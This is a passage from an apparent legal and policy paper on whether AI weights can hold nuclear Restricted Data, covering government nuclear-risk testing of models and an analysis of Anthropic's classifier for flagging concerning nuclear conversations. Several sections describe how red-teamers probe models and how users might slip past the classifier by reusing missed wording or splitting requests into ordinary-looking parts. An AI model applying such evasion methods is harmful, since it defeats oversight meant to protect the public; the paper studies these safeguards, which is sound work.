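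Mark and Scher write about AI research and the release of dangerous models in general, so they do not directly answer whether nuclear information in a weights file is restricted. The doctrine would be a serious obstacle if DOE claimed authority over every model that could reason about nuclear physics, but much less of one if DOE objected to a single weights file because the model could reproduce a page of a secret report. The argument about capability has the same limit, because a memorised page is data in any ordinary sense.

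### How DOE treats simulation software

DOE has decades of experience with software that produces sensitive nuclear information when given the right input. It treats programs written for weapon design very differently from general physics programs.

Government classification guidance has treated every description of a simulation program (usually called a "code" in this field) developed for weapon design as classified, except the program's name. This is presumably because such a program contains information about which physical effects matter, how to approximate them and what earlier tests showed.

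In 1999 federal prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, partly under the Atomic Energy Act, for copying weapons files onto portable tapes. The files included source code for simulating weapons, input files with the dimensions of particular weapons, and libraries of test results and material properties. The prosecutors' case therefore went beyond simulation results. Lee pleaded guilty to one count under a different law and the government dropped the other charges, so the court never ruled on whether the programs were restricted data.

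MCNP is a general physics code developed at Los Alamos that tracks neutrons and other particles through materials. People use it for reactors, radiation shielding and medical physics. The Department of Energy controls it under Part 810, and the department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* describes Part 810 as covering exports of unclassified nuclear technology. MCNP is not restricted data merely because someone could use it in work that produces restricted data.

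Access to MCNP is controlled, but many people get the code. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge distributed 3,029 copies in fiscal 2024, according to quarterly figures from RSICC (2025). It may supply MCNP to US persons and to citizens of countries on an approved list, and it sometimes arranges restricted or cloud access for others, case by case. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises foreign applicants to request the version without source code to avoid possible delays. DOE was also considering whether to bring SCALE, another nuclear code, under Part 810, according to an undated RSICC presentation.

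A model trained on weapons documents resembles a weapons code, because people put restricted information into it, while a general model resembles MCNP. By this comparison, whether software is restricted depends on what went into it, and the possibility of a restricted output is not enough. That supports restricting Chandler's successors if the laboratories train them on restricted data, and counts against restricting a model that can only combine public facts. DOE's cloud arrangement for MCNP also fits the view that access controls affect who can use a program but not whether it is classified.

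The comparison with simulation codes is less helpful for a general model that has memorised a leaked passage. The model's developer may not know the passage is there, and no reviewer can find it by reading the weights file, whereas a simulation code's programmers know what they wrote into it and a reviewer can read the source line by line. DOE has no obvious precedent for general software that contains one secret in an unknown place.

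### What a developer's warnings would prove

Even if a weights file incorporated restricted data, publishing it would violate section 2274(b) only if the developer had reason to believe that someone would use the data to injure the country or give a foreign nation an advantage. Zhang and Henderson think public warnings such as Anthropic's October 2024 statement could help prove that a developer had such reason. Anthropic had warned a year earlier that advanced models might pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years, and in the 2024 statement it wrote that "we are now substantially closer to such risks".

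A statement like that is fairly weak evidence that any particular file contains restricted data, because it concerns a class of models and several kinds of weapon, and much of it is a forecast. A developer could accept all of it and still have no reason to think that a given model contained restricted data.

An internal test report would be much stronger evidence, especially if experts had told the developer that a particular model gave accurate answers they would not want published. A direct warning from DOE, like the ones *The Progressive*'s editors received, would be stronger still. The developer's response would matter too, because publishing the weights after such a warning looks very different from keeping them on a server and adding a filter.

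The government would still have to connect the data to its use. Anyone, including a foreign weapons programme, can download an open-weight model, so "advantage to a foreign nation" would be the easier of the two to prove. The developer could answer that a programme able to use the information probably had it already. That answer would be more convincing for a leaked passage still on the web than for new information.

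A developer could not protect itself by saying nothing. If "reason to believe" depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded, a court could consider warnings from other companies and the government. But a rule that used a developer's own tests against it would still give companies a reason to test less or record less of what they found.

Warnings might matter more under section 2277, the offence for insiders, because it requires no expectation of injury and its "reason to believe" test concerns whether the data is restricted. The section covers government contractors, and several AI companies have federal contracts. A contractor that had written about restricted information in one of its models, and then published the weights, would find it hard to deny having reason to believe the information was there.

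## How the government tests models for nuclear knowledge

Developers and outside researchers generally can't see DOE's classification guides, so the government's own tests are the most likely way for anyone to discover restricted data in a model.

### Why the job went to DOE

Researchers can often write test questions and answers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from published science, as Li, Pan and colleagues did for the WMDP benchmark. But in nuclear weapons work, the correct answers to the most revealing questions are restricted data, and a university researcher who worked them out might be creating restricted data. Even a question can disclose sensitive information if it shows what a weapon designer has to worry about.

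President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan tools for evaluating AI models. The tools had to cover nuclear threats as well as nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats.

A year later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release. The institute's responsibilities included cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks but not nuclear risk, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE".

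DOE led both the classified and unclassified tests for nuclear risk. For cyber risk, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, got the classified tests while Commerce kept the unclassified ones, so secrecy alone doesn't fully explain the nuclear exception. The White House gave no reason for it, but a likely one is that an unclassified question can produce a classified answer. A Commerce tester might not recognise that an answer was restricted and could save it on an ordinary computer. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, who ran the NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

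### What NSM-25 required

Section 3.3(f)(iii) of the memorandum directed DOE, mainly through the NNSA, to "seek to develop" a way to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. It called for facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used restricted data. The NNSA was to write automated tests, keep them current, and build an interface for experts to question models directly.

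The facilities also needed "technical and legal tooling" for bringing in government, open-weight and proprietary models. Open-weight models are easy to bring in because the NNSA can download them. Testers could query a proprietary model through the developer's own service, but the questions and answers would then be stored on the developer's computers. That is acceptable for unclassified questions. For questions based on restricted data, either the government must approve the developer's computers or the developer must send the weights to the government.

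A developer that gives the government a copy of its model to test may not get it back, since staff could have trouble showing that a file from a classified system contains no classified information. This matters little to the developer, which still has the original. The government's handling of the copy is also poor evidence about the legal status of the original, because staff may lock up the copy just because it has been on a classified system.

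The NNSA had until April 2025 to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, and it had to finish within 30 days of receiving the model "at an appropriate classification level". Negotiations over the transfer did not count towards the 30 days. The NNSA had to test the model as it stood and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or other changes that might improve its performance. Testing the unmodified model shows roughly what an ordinary user could get from it, while testing a modified one comes closer to showing what someone with the weights file could get.

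DOE also had to send the president an assessment by July 2025 and every year after that. Each had to summarise the findings, comment on whether the test methods were good enough, and recommend any corrective action. The White House said this included action needed to "safeguard and prevent unauthorized disclosure of restricted data or other classified information" under the Atomic Energy Act.

That clause is probably the closest a published presidential directive has come to addressing the question of weights. It implies that testing a commercial model might reveal a breach of the Act. The clause could conceivably refer only to the NNSA's own test records, but the corrective action was meant to resolve "issues identified in the evaluations", which sounds more like problems with the models. The word "safeguard" also suggests continuing custody of something that already exists, such as a weights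 file, rather than an answer the model has not yet written.

The clause shows that its drafters thought the Act might apply to what the tests found, but it does not establish that weights can be restricted data. It called for a recommendation from DOE and left open whether to protect the weights, the outputs or both. A president also cannot widen the Act's definition by memorandum.

Another part of NSM-25 directed DOE, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to consider how AI analysis might affect declassification decisions, because AI systems had already extracted hidden information from redacted and anonymised data. If a model can combine two declassified facts into something sensitive, officials can be more careful about which facts they release. This does not require classifying the model, but it does not protect against the use of facts that are already public.

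### What changed in June 2026

All of these deadlines fell after President Trump took office. He rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day, January 20, 2025, but NSM-25 stayed in force for another 16 months. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it, along with its "associated guidance". In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House called NSM-25 outdated and complained that it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". That complaint has no obvious connection to testing models for nuclear knowledge, so the testing provisions may have been rescinded only because the whole document was.

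The public text of NSPM-11 does not direct DOE to test models for nuclear knowledge. DOE is to help plan computing facilities and an AI test range, exchange data and models with other agencies, and apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science and defence. It is also to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology from threats such as theft. These partnerships may include joint red-teaming, but given their purpose, they are not an obvious replacement for the old nuclear tests. Under NSPM-11, the Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence are to standardise test methods for national security AI.

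NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex by early September 2026. The annex could again assign DOE to test models for nuclear knowledge, and people without clearances would not know.

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a classified benchmark, but only for "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA director uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not name DOE, but it allows coordination with other agencies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, connects the order to alarm about hacking, especially after Anthropic disclosed how well its Claude Mythos model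 found software flaws.

A model with extensive knowledge of weapon physics but mediocre hacking ability would therefore not qualify. The most capable models tend to be good at many things, so the benchmark would probably identify most of the models the NNSA would want to see, but it would not measure their nuclear knowledge.

| Risk | Who led testing under NSM-25 | Public arrangements since June 2026 |
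|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, through the NNSA | No published directive names a lead agency |
| Cyber | Commerce for unclassified tests, the NSA for classified ones | The NSA decides which models are covered; Commerce has its own agreements with developers |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce for unclassified tests; several agencies were to plan classified ones | Commerce's agreements with developers |

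Officials finished the voluntary framework in August. They had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still not public on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

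It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) considers the framework voluntary "in name only", and the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities. The disclaimer applies only to the section of the order that creates the framework, so it does not limit any power DOE has under the Atomic Energy Act.

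The Commerce Department continues to test models under separate agreements through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

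CAISI also chairs Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), an interagency group that includes DOE. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists DOE and ten of its national laboratories among the founding members in November 2024, and includes radiological and nuclear security among the group's subjects. Members carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The group had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST described TRAINS as a way of carrying out NSM-25, so the group has lost one of its original justifications, but agencies can still share their expertise without a presidential memorandum.

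### DOE's remaining authority and money

The day after NSM-25 came out, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) announced that the NNSA would lead nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models for the government. The department's web page *AI*, which was online after the change of administration but before the rescission, described the same role. Since June 2026, no published order has given the department that lead.

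The NNSA can probably continue the work anyway. Its founding law makes nonproliferation and reducing the danger from weapons of mass destruction part of its mission, and NSPM-11 leaves agencies' legal authority intact. Anyone may test an open-weight model, and a developer can agree to let the NNSA test a closed one, as Anthropic has. The NNSA lost a presidential assignment with deadlines and a yearly report, but NSM-25 had not given it the power to make a developer hand over a model.

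The most clearly documented funding for test facilities comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.372 million investment in the NNSA that began in December 2025. The money also pays for wildfire monitoring and a tool for assessing radiation emergencies, and the fund gives no separate figure for AI. The NNSA had committed about $7.8 million of the total.

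The fund justified its investment by saying the NNSA's AI infrastructure was so limited that it "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". In NSM-25, the White House had asked the NNSA to seek that capability by February 2025. The NNSA may have tested models by then, but it evidently did not have the quick, routine system that the White House wanted.

The NNSA's regular budget is harder to interpret. The Department of Energy (2025) lists the Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation among the offices that manage its nonproliferation money. Smith's title suggests that this office was responsible for the testing. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $685.6 million for nuclear counterterrorism and incident response, up 29 percent from $531.5 million. Congress may not approve that amount, and the programme covers much more than AI,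 so the increase is weak evidence about model testing.

More money is available for using AI. A 2025 budget law provided $115 million to speed up nuclear security missions through AI, according to another volume of the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced its first enterprise-wide cloud system authorised for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. The system's first announced use is the Genesis Mission. Such a system might also be able to hold a company's weights and a restricted answer key together, though the NNSA has not announced that use.

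### What a test can show about weights

If an NNSA expert questions a model and gets a statement that is restricted under DOE's guides, the test doesn't show whether the weights contained that statement. The model might have memorised it, worked it out or found it with a tool.

Testers can rule out some of these explanations. They can switch off web search and other tools and ask again. They can also ask the developer to search its training text for the statement, although the request might reveal something restricted. If they have the weights, they can calculate the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of a restricted document, as Cooper and colleagues did with novels. That calculation requires the document and the weights on the same computer, which is a good reason to have a facility cleared for restricted data. A high probability for a long, distinctive passage would be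 strong evidence of memorisation, but even if the probability were low, the model could have learned the same information in other words.

The expert could also supply the answer by accident. A weapon designer knows which follow-up questions to ask, and each correction of a wrong answer narrows the possibilities. Testers can check for this by giving the same prompts to a much weaker model. If it produces the same statement, most of the information probably came from the prompts.

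Results from a fine-tuned model depend on what the testers trained it on. If a model produces a restricted statement after training on a few unrelated examples, like those Łucki, Wei and colleagues used, the original weights probably held the information or the means to derive it. If testers trained the model on weapons documents, they may have added the information themselves. Their modified copy could then be classified matter while the developer's original is not.

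A failure to find anything is weaker evidence. If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the highest success rate that they cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails to produce a particular statement in 1,000 attempts, its chance of producing it on any one attempt could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of producing the statement at least once. The calculation also applies only to one wording of one question and one version of the model. Someone else might find a better prompt, or remove the training that makes the model refuse.

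Testing for risk is also different from testing for restricted data. A model could help a would-be bomb-maker by explaining public information clearly, without producing anything restricted, or it could state a restricted detail that is of little use to anyone. Radiological risk includes dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and much of the information about them probably falls outside section 11(y). Other DOE officials would therefore still have to make the classification decision after an alarming test result.

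### Why the results stay secret

If the NNSA published a model's answers and marked the correct ones, it would be publishing restricted data and officially confirming its accuracy. Scores for individual questions would be nearly as revealing, because readers could ask the model the same questions and know which answers to trust. DOE's no-comment policy exists to prevent this kind of confirmation.

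Even announcing which models had passed could reveal which had failed. If the NNSA cleared nine open-weight models and said nothing about a tenth, people looking for restricted data would know which one to download. To avoid this, the NNSA would have to stay silent about all ten.

Developers may not learn the details either. Anthropic has acknowledged that the NNSA needed to keep certain information classified even while they worked together. NSM-25 made Commerce's institute the main channel for giving developers findings about dangerous models and recommending fixes. A company without cleared staff could learn that its model had a problem but not which answer had caused it, which would make it hard to fix the model precisely or dispute the finding.

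Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to notice a badly designed test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the cyber benchmark because the NSA both sets the classified standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The same objection applies to nuclear tests, but the remedy would be harder to arrange because the federally funded centres that know most about nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, all work for the NNSA.

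## What developers and the NNSA have done together

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, six months before the president assigned it such testing in NSM-25. Anthropic took part voluntarily. The company has not published what the tests found, but it has explained how they led to a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear matters. It has also released enough figures to estimate roughly how well the classifier might work.

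### Red-teaming Claude

The NNSA's experts first tested whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance to develop weapons. By the time Anthropic announced the work in November 2024, the pilot also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Axios reported that it would run until February 2025. The pilot would therefore last about ten months, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet two months after it began. Results for one model don't automatically apply to the next, because the weights are different. The 30-day limit in NSM-25 would have helped with this problem.

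Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. In such an environment, testers can ask questions that are too sensitive for a company's own servers. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

It is less clear whether the testers could use restricted data. Approval for Top Secret material does not automatically cover it. The NNSA announced its first enterprise-wide cloud for Secret Restricted Data only in June 2026, though it may have had smaller approved systems before then.

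Anthropic kept Claude on sale throughout the pilot, which is consistent with the testers finding nothing restricted, but also with their finding something and dealing with it quietly. If DOE had formally decided that Claude had produced new restricted data, it should have published a notice, as it did for SILEX, and no notice since then has become well known. But DOE would not have had to publish one for a passage that Claude had memorised from a leaked government document, so the lack of a notice is weak evidence that the tests found nothing.

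### Building a filter without sharing secrets

After a year of red-teaming, the two sides started work on the classifier, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The classifier is an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign, much as a spam filter sorts email.

The NNSA knew what a dangerous conversation would look like, but it could not tell Anthropic some of the reasons because they were classified. Anthropic had real conversations about nuclear subjects that it could not show the NNSA without violating its users' privacy.

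The NNSA first wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish possible weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, whose staff then used it to build the classifier. To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

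This was a sensible way around the problem, but it limits what the classifier can detect. A list that the NNSA can share presumably leaves out the restricted details. The classifier can therefore learn what a conversation about building a weapon usually looks like, but probably not whether a particular answer is restricted, or even correct. It should flag a conversation in which a user openly asks for help with a bomb and gets nonsense back, but it might miss a restricted detail in what looks like an ordinary physics discussion. DOE's handbook for reviewers has a similar weakness.

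The test also favored the classifier. The indicators and the example prompts both came from the NNSA, so the artificial prompts probably resembled what Anthropic had built the classifier to catch. Anthropic does not say whether it scored the final version on new prompts or on ones it had already used to adjust the classifier. If it reused them, the results would be inflated.

### What the test results imply

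Anthropic reported three figures. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, it wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct overall. As Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* points out, it therefore labelled 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations as benign. (Axios first reported this the wrong way round, as benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected it.)

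These figures reveal the mix of prompts. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so if s is the share of prompts that were concerning,

0.052 × s = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038,

which gives s ≈ 0.73. About 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts in total. A test with 316 prompts would match all three percentages:

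| | Labelled concerning | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The real numbers may be slightly different, but the number of benign prompts was probably somewhere around 80. That is a small sample for judging how often the classifier raises false alarms. By the same calculation that applies to red-teaming attempts that all fail, the highest false-positive rate that 85 benign prompts without an error cannot rule out, at 95 percent confidence, is

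1 − 0.05^(1/85) ≈ 3.5 percent.

With 80 benign prompts, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be nearly 4 percent. Anthropic took the lack of false positives to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate education, medicine or research, but the result is also consistent with a classifier that flags one legitimate conversation in 30. With 231 concerning prompts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 91 to 97 percent. These ranges assume that the prompts were independent. If many were variations on the same few NNSA examples, the rates are less certain than the ranges suggest.

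A false-positive rate of 3.5 percent would not matter much if most conversations were concerning, as they were in the test. In real use, concerning conversations are probably very rare. If π is the share of conversations that are concerning, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose that users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and that 100 of them, or one in 10,000, are concerning. (Anthropic has not published the real proportion.) The classifier catches about 95 of the 100, and the number of false alarms depends on f:

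| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 95 | about 35,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Anthropic's test cannot distinguish these three cases. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1 percent would have taken about 3,000 benign prompts with no errors, and ruling out a rate above 0.01 percent would have taken about 30,000. Many of those prompts would have been easy to write, because nobody needs a clearance to ask about cancer treatment or reactor safety. Borderline prompts are harder, because only the NNSA may know the right label.

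The headline accuracy figure also depends heavily on the share of conversations that are benign. A useless classifier that labelled everything benign would be right 99.99 percent of the time in the example with a million conversations, but only 27 percent of the time on Anthropic's test.

### What happened with real users

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already running it experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic, but did not say what percentage. A concerning conversation can therefore go undetected either because it wasn't monitored or because the classifier mislabeled it. If Anthropic monitored 10 percent of conversations, for example, the chance of catching any one concerning conversation would be about 9.5 percent. Someone who had 20 such conversations would have about an 86 percent chance of being flagged at least once, if the chances were independent.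 They might not be, since a user can reuse wording that the classifier has already missed.

Real conversations were messier than the artificial ones. Events in the Middle East had led many people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together, in a second step called hierarchical summarisation. The extra context showed that the conversations were harmless.

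Those false alarms confirm that the actual false-positive rate was above zero, but not how far above. They also show why a fairly high rate might be tolerable, because a false alarm does little harm if it only leads to another automated check. It does real harm if it blocks a student's question or gets an account banned. Anthropic describes the classifier as monitoring traffic and does not say that it stopped answers from reaching users. If it did not, Anthropic could identify a user who had obtained dangerous information but could not take it back.

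Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier works in live use came from its own red-teamers. Some of them, unaware that it was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine tests, and the classifier flagged them. This is stronger evidence than another test on artificial data because nobody wrote the prompts with the classifier in mind. But deliberately alarming prompts may be easier to detect than the questions of an engineer who patiently splits a project into ordinary-looking parts.

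In the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked whether the safeguard would work. One critic was Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. She considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "a magic trick and security theater" (AI Now Institute, *Anthropic Has a Plan*). She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

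She is right that a filter doesn't show that a model knows secrets. Anthropic could report a perfect detection rate for a filter on a model that knew no more than an undergraduate. The rest of her argument is less convincing because it leaves out synthesis and the help a model can give by explaining public information clearly. Developers would also struggle to be sure that their training data contain no secrets. If they train on much of the web, they could easily pick up something like the mistakenly declassified reports in the *Progressive* case without knowing it.

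The NNSA's year of red-teaming could have tested Khlaaf's claim directly. If the testers found no sensitive information in Claude, the classifier is mainly a precaution for later models. If they did find some, the classifier is already needed, and it becomes much more urgent to determine what the weights contain. Without the results, outsiders can't tell which is the case.

### What a system card discloses

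Developers usually publish a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and risks, when they announce a major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, shows how little an outsider may learn from one about tests for nuclear risks. Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", to test it for several kinds of risk, among them chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Anthropic wrote that it had used the results in its overall risk assessment, but its short account of the outside testing does not identify the organisations or separate the nuclear results from the rest.

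The card gives much more detail about chemical and biological risks than about nuclear risk. About 13 pages cover them, with headings for expert red-teaming, automated tests and trials of how much the model helps people plan biological work. The table of contents has no heading for nuclear risk. Anthropic's summary of catastrophic risks covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not nuclear weapons.

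One explanation is that Anthropic considers nuclear weapons a smaller danger, since even a model that gives excellent advice can't supply enriched uranium. Another is that the NNSA tests models for nuclear risks and the results are classified. Both could be true, but it isn't certain that the NNSA tested this model, because the government organisations could have been other US agencies or those of another country.

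Biologists can read the section on biological risk, criticise the tests and sometimes repeat them, but readers interested in nuclear risk learn only that some testing took place under a heading that includes it. This makes it harder for them to work out whether a model's weights hold restricted data.

### When the government fell out with Anthropic

The partnership survived the change of administration in January 2025, which Axios had considered uncertain two months earlier. It then ran into a dispute unrelated to nuclear testing, in which Anthropic refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On February 27, 2026, the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth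 also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The order affected the NNSA because testing a model means running it. The president's social media post told agencies to "immediately cease" working with the technology and allowed six months to phase it out, though a sensible official might distinguish relying on Claude from checking whether it is dangerous. An NNSA spokesperson said only that DOE was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. DOE gave The Hill a similar answer nearly two weeks later, and *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) described the future of the nuclear-risk work as unclear. Some other agencies had removed Claude within hours of the order.

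By October 2026, Anthropic's relations with the federal government were mixed. The company was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to revisit a 2–1 ruling on its supply-chain designation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). That month, Anthropic's *Partnerships* listed a commitment of $150 million over three years to DOE's Genesis Mission and a new agreement offering government customers a 40 percent discount. Neither announcement mentioned nuclear testing.

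OpenAI and Google are also working with DOE. They joined Anthropic, Nvidia and AMD in contributing resources to the Genesis Mission's consortium, which was set up to work on scientific and technical challenges. The contributions are part of a $2.4 billion package of AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A company can give DOE computing time without asking the NNSA to assess what its models can reveal about weapons, so these contributions are not evidence that any company has requested such an assessment.

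### What the arrangement means for the law

In this partnership, the Atomic Energy Act mainly restricted the government. Anthropic chose to let the NNSA test its models and to build the classifier, and it decided how much traffic to monitor. The NNSA could not lawfully give restricted data to staff without clearances, so it had to turn what it knew into a list it could share. Anthropic had to trust that the list was a good guide to what the NNSA had left out.

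Sharing information this way also limits what a developer knows about its own model. If prosecutors later argued that Anthropic had reason to believe that Claude's weights contained restricted data, a general list of indicators would be weaker evidence than a warning about a particular answer. Secrecy can therefore reduce a developer's legal risk while making it harder for the developer to fix its model.

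The classifier examines conversations and does not alter the weights. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, for instance, are the same underlying model, but Fable has added classifiers. The classifier therefore offers no protection once the weights are stolen, and only security around the file can prevent the theft.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also includes Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt it. That is plausible for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, but the tool would do little for one that publishes its model weights.

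## What restricted status would mean for developers and for published models

If DOE found that a company's 140-gigabyte weights file contained a memorised passage from a leaked weapons report, and a court agreed that the file was restricted, the company would have classified matter on ordinary commercial servers run by staff without clearances. DOE has rules for private businesses that hold restricted data, but it wrote them mainly for companies in the nuclear industry.

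### Who could lawfully hold the file

The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* bars DOE from giving a person access to restricted data until that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" have been investigated. Besides a clearance, the person must need the information for work, and a private employer must have a government contract or an access permit that covers the information.

The company in this example could not get a permit, because permits do not cover weapons information. If the passage had been about enriching uranium in centrifuges, the company could in principle get a permit under Part 725 of the Code of Federal Regulations, but it would have to show that it might plausibly take part in enrichment or use centrifuges in its business. Confidential reactor data is much easier to get, since an applicant needs only a potential use for it.

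DOE can waive requirements in Part 725 if the law allows it and the risk is acceptable. A waiver for weapons data would remove the main limit on the permits, so a government contract seems more likely. Without a contract, the company would probably have to give the file to DOE or destroy it.

Part 1016 sets the security rules for permit holders. It would not strictly apply to a company that could not get a permit, but it is a good public guide to what DOE expects. The Department of Energy's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* (2017) gives these requirements:

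| Level of the data | Clearance for a permit holder's staff | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | L(X), after a mid-level background check | Approved locked container or vault; first-class mail allowed |
| Secret | Q(X), after a fuller background check | The same storage, plus access logs and signed receipts; courier, registered mail or similar |
| Top Secret | None, because permits do not cover it | Outside Part 1016 |

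A weights file would presumably be classified at the level of the most sensitive information in it. Classified matter too large for a safe must be kept in a separate security area, with a cleared person at every unlocked entrance during working hours. If the area needs armed guards, they must carry "sidearms of 9mm or greater". The rules are much less specific about computers, requiring only that DOE approve them. A drive holding Confidential weights could travel by first-class mail, but the company could not send the same file over its own network unless DOE had approved it.

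The Department of Energy put the historical number of permit holders at "between zero and five", so it has little experience running this system for a whole industry. The rules may also expire, because the department included Parts 725 and 1016 in the same expiry plan as Part 1045. Foley & Lardner reported no timetable for a final decision.

### Staff, servers and copies

Many AI researchers would have trouble getting a clearance. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Some of those researchers are presumably US citizens now. Part 725 bars non-citizens from applying for permits, but employees work under their employer's permit, so their own clearance is the main obstacle.

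Most staff might not need a clearance. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Limiting that access helps prevent theft but does less to protect restricted data, because an engineer who can question the unfiltered model might get the secret passage without opening the file. The people who test the model's answers would probably need clearances too.

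The company would also need DOE's permission to export the file, even to keep a copy at a data centre in Dublin. Commercial cloud computing is possible, since the NNSA has an approved system with Amazon Web Services. But a popular chatbot runs on many machines, and each machine that loads the weights would need approval.

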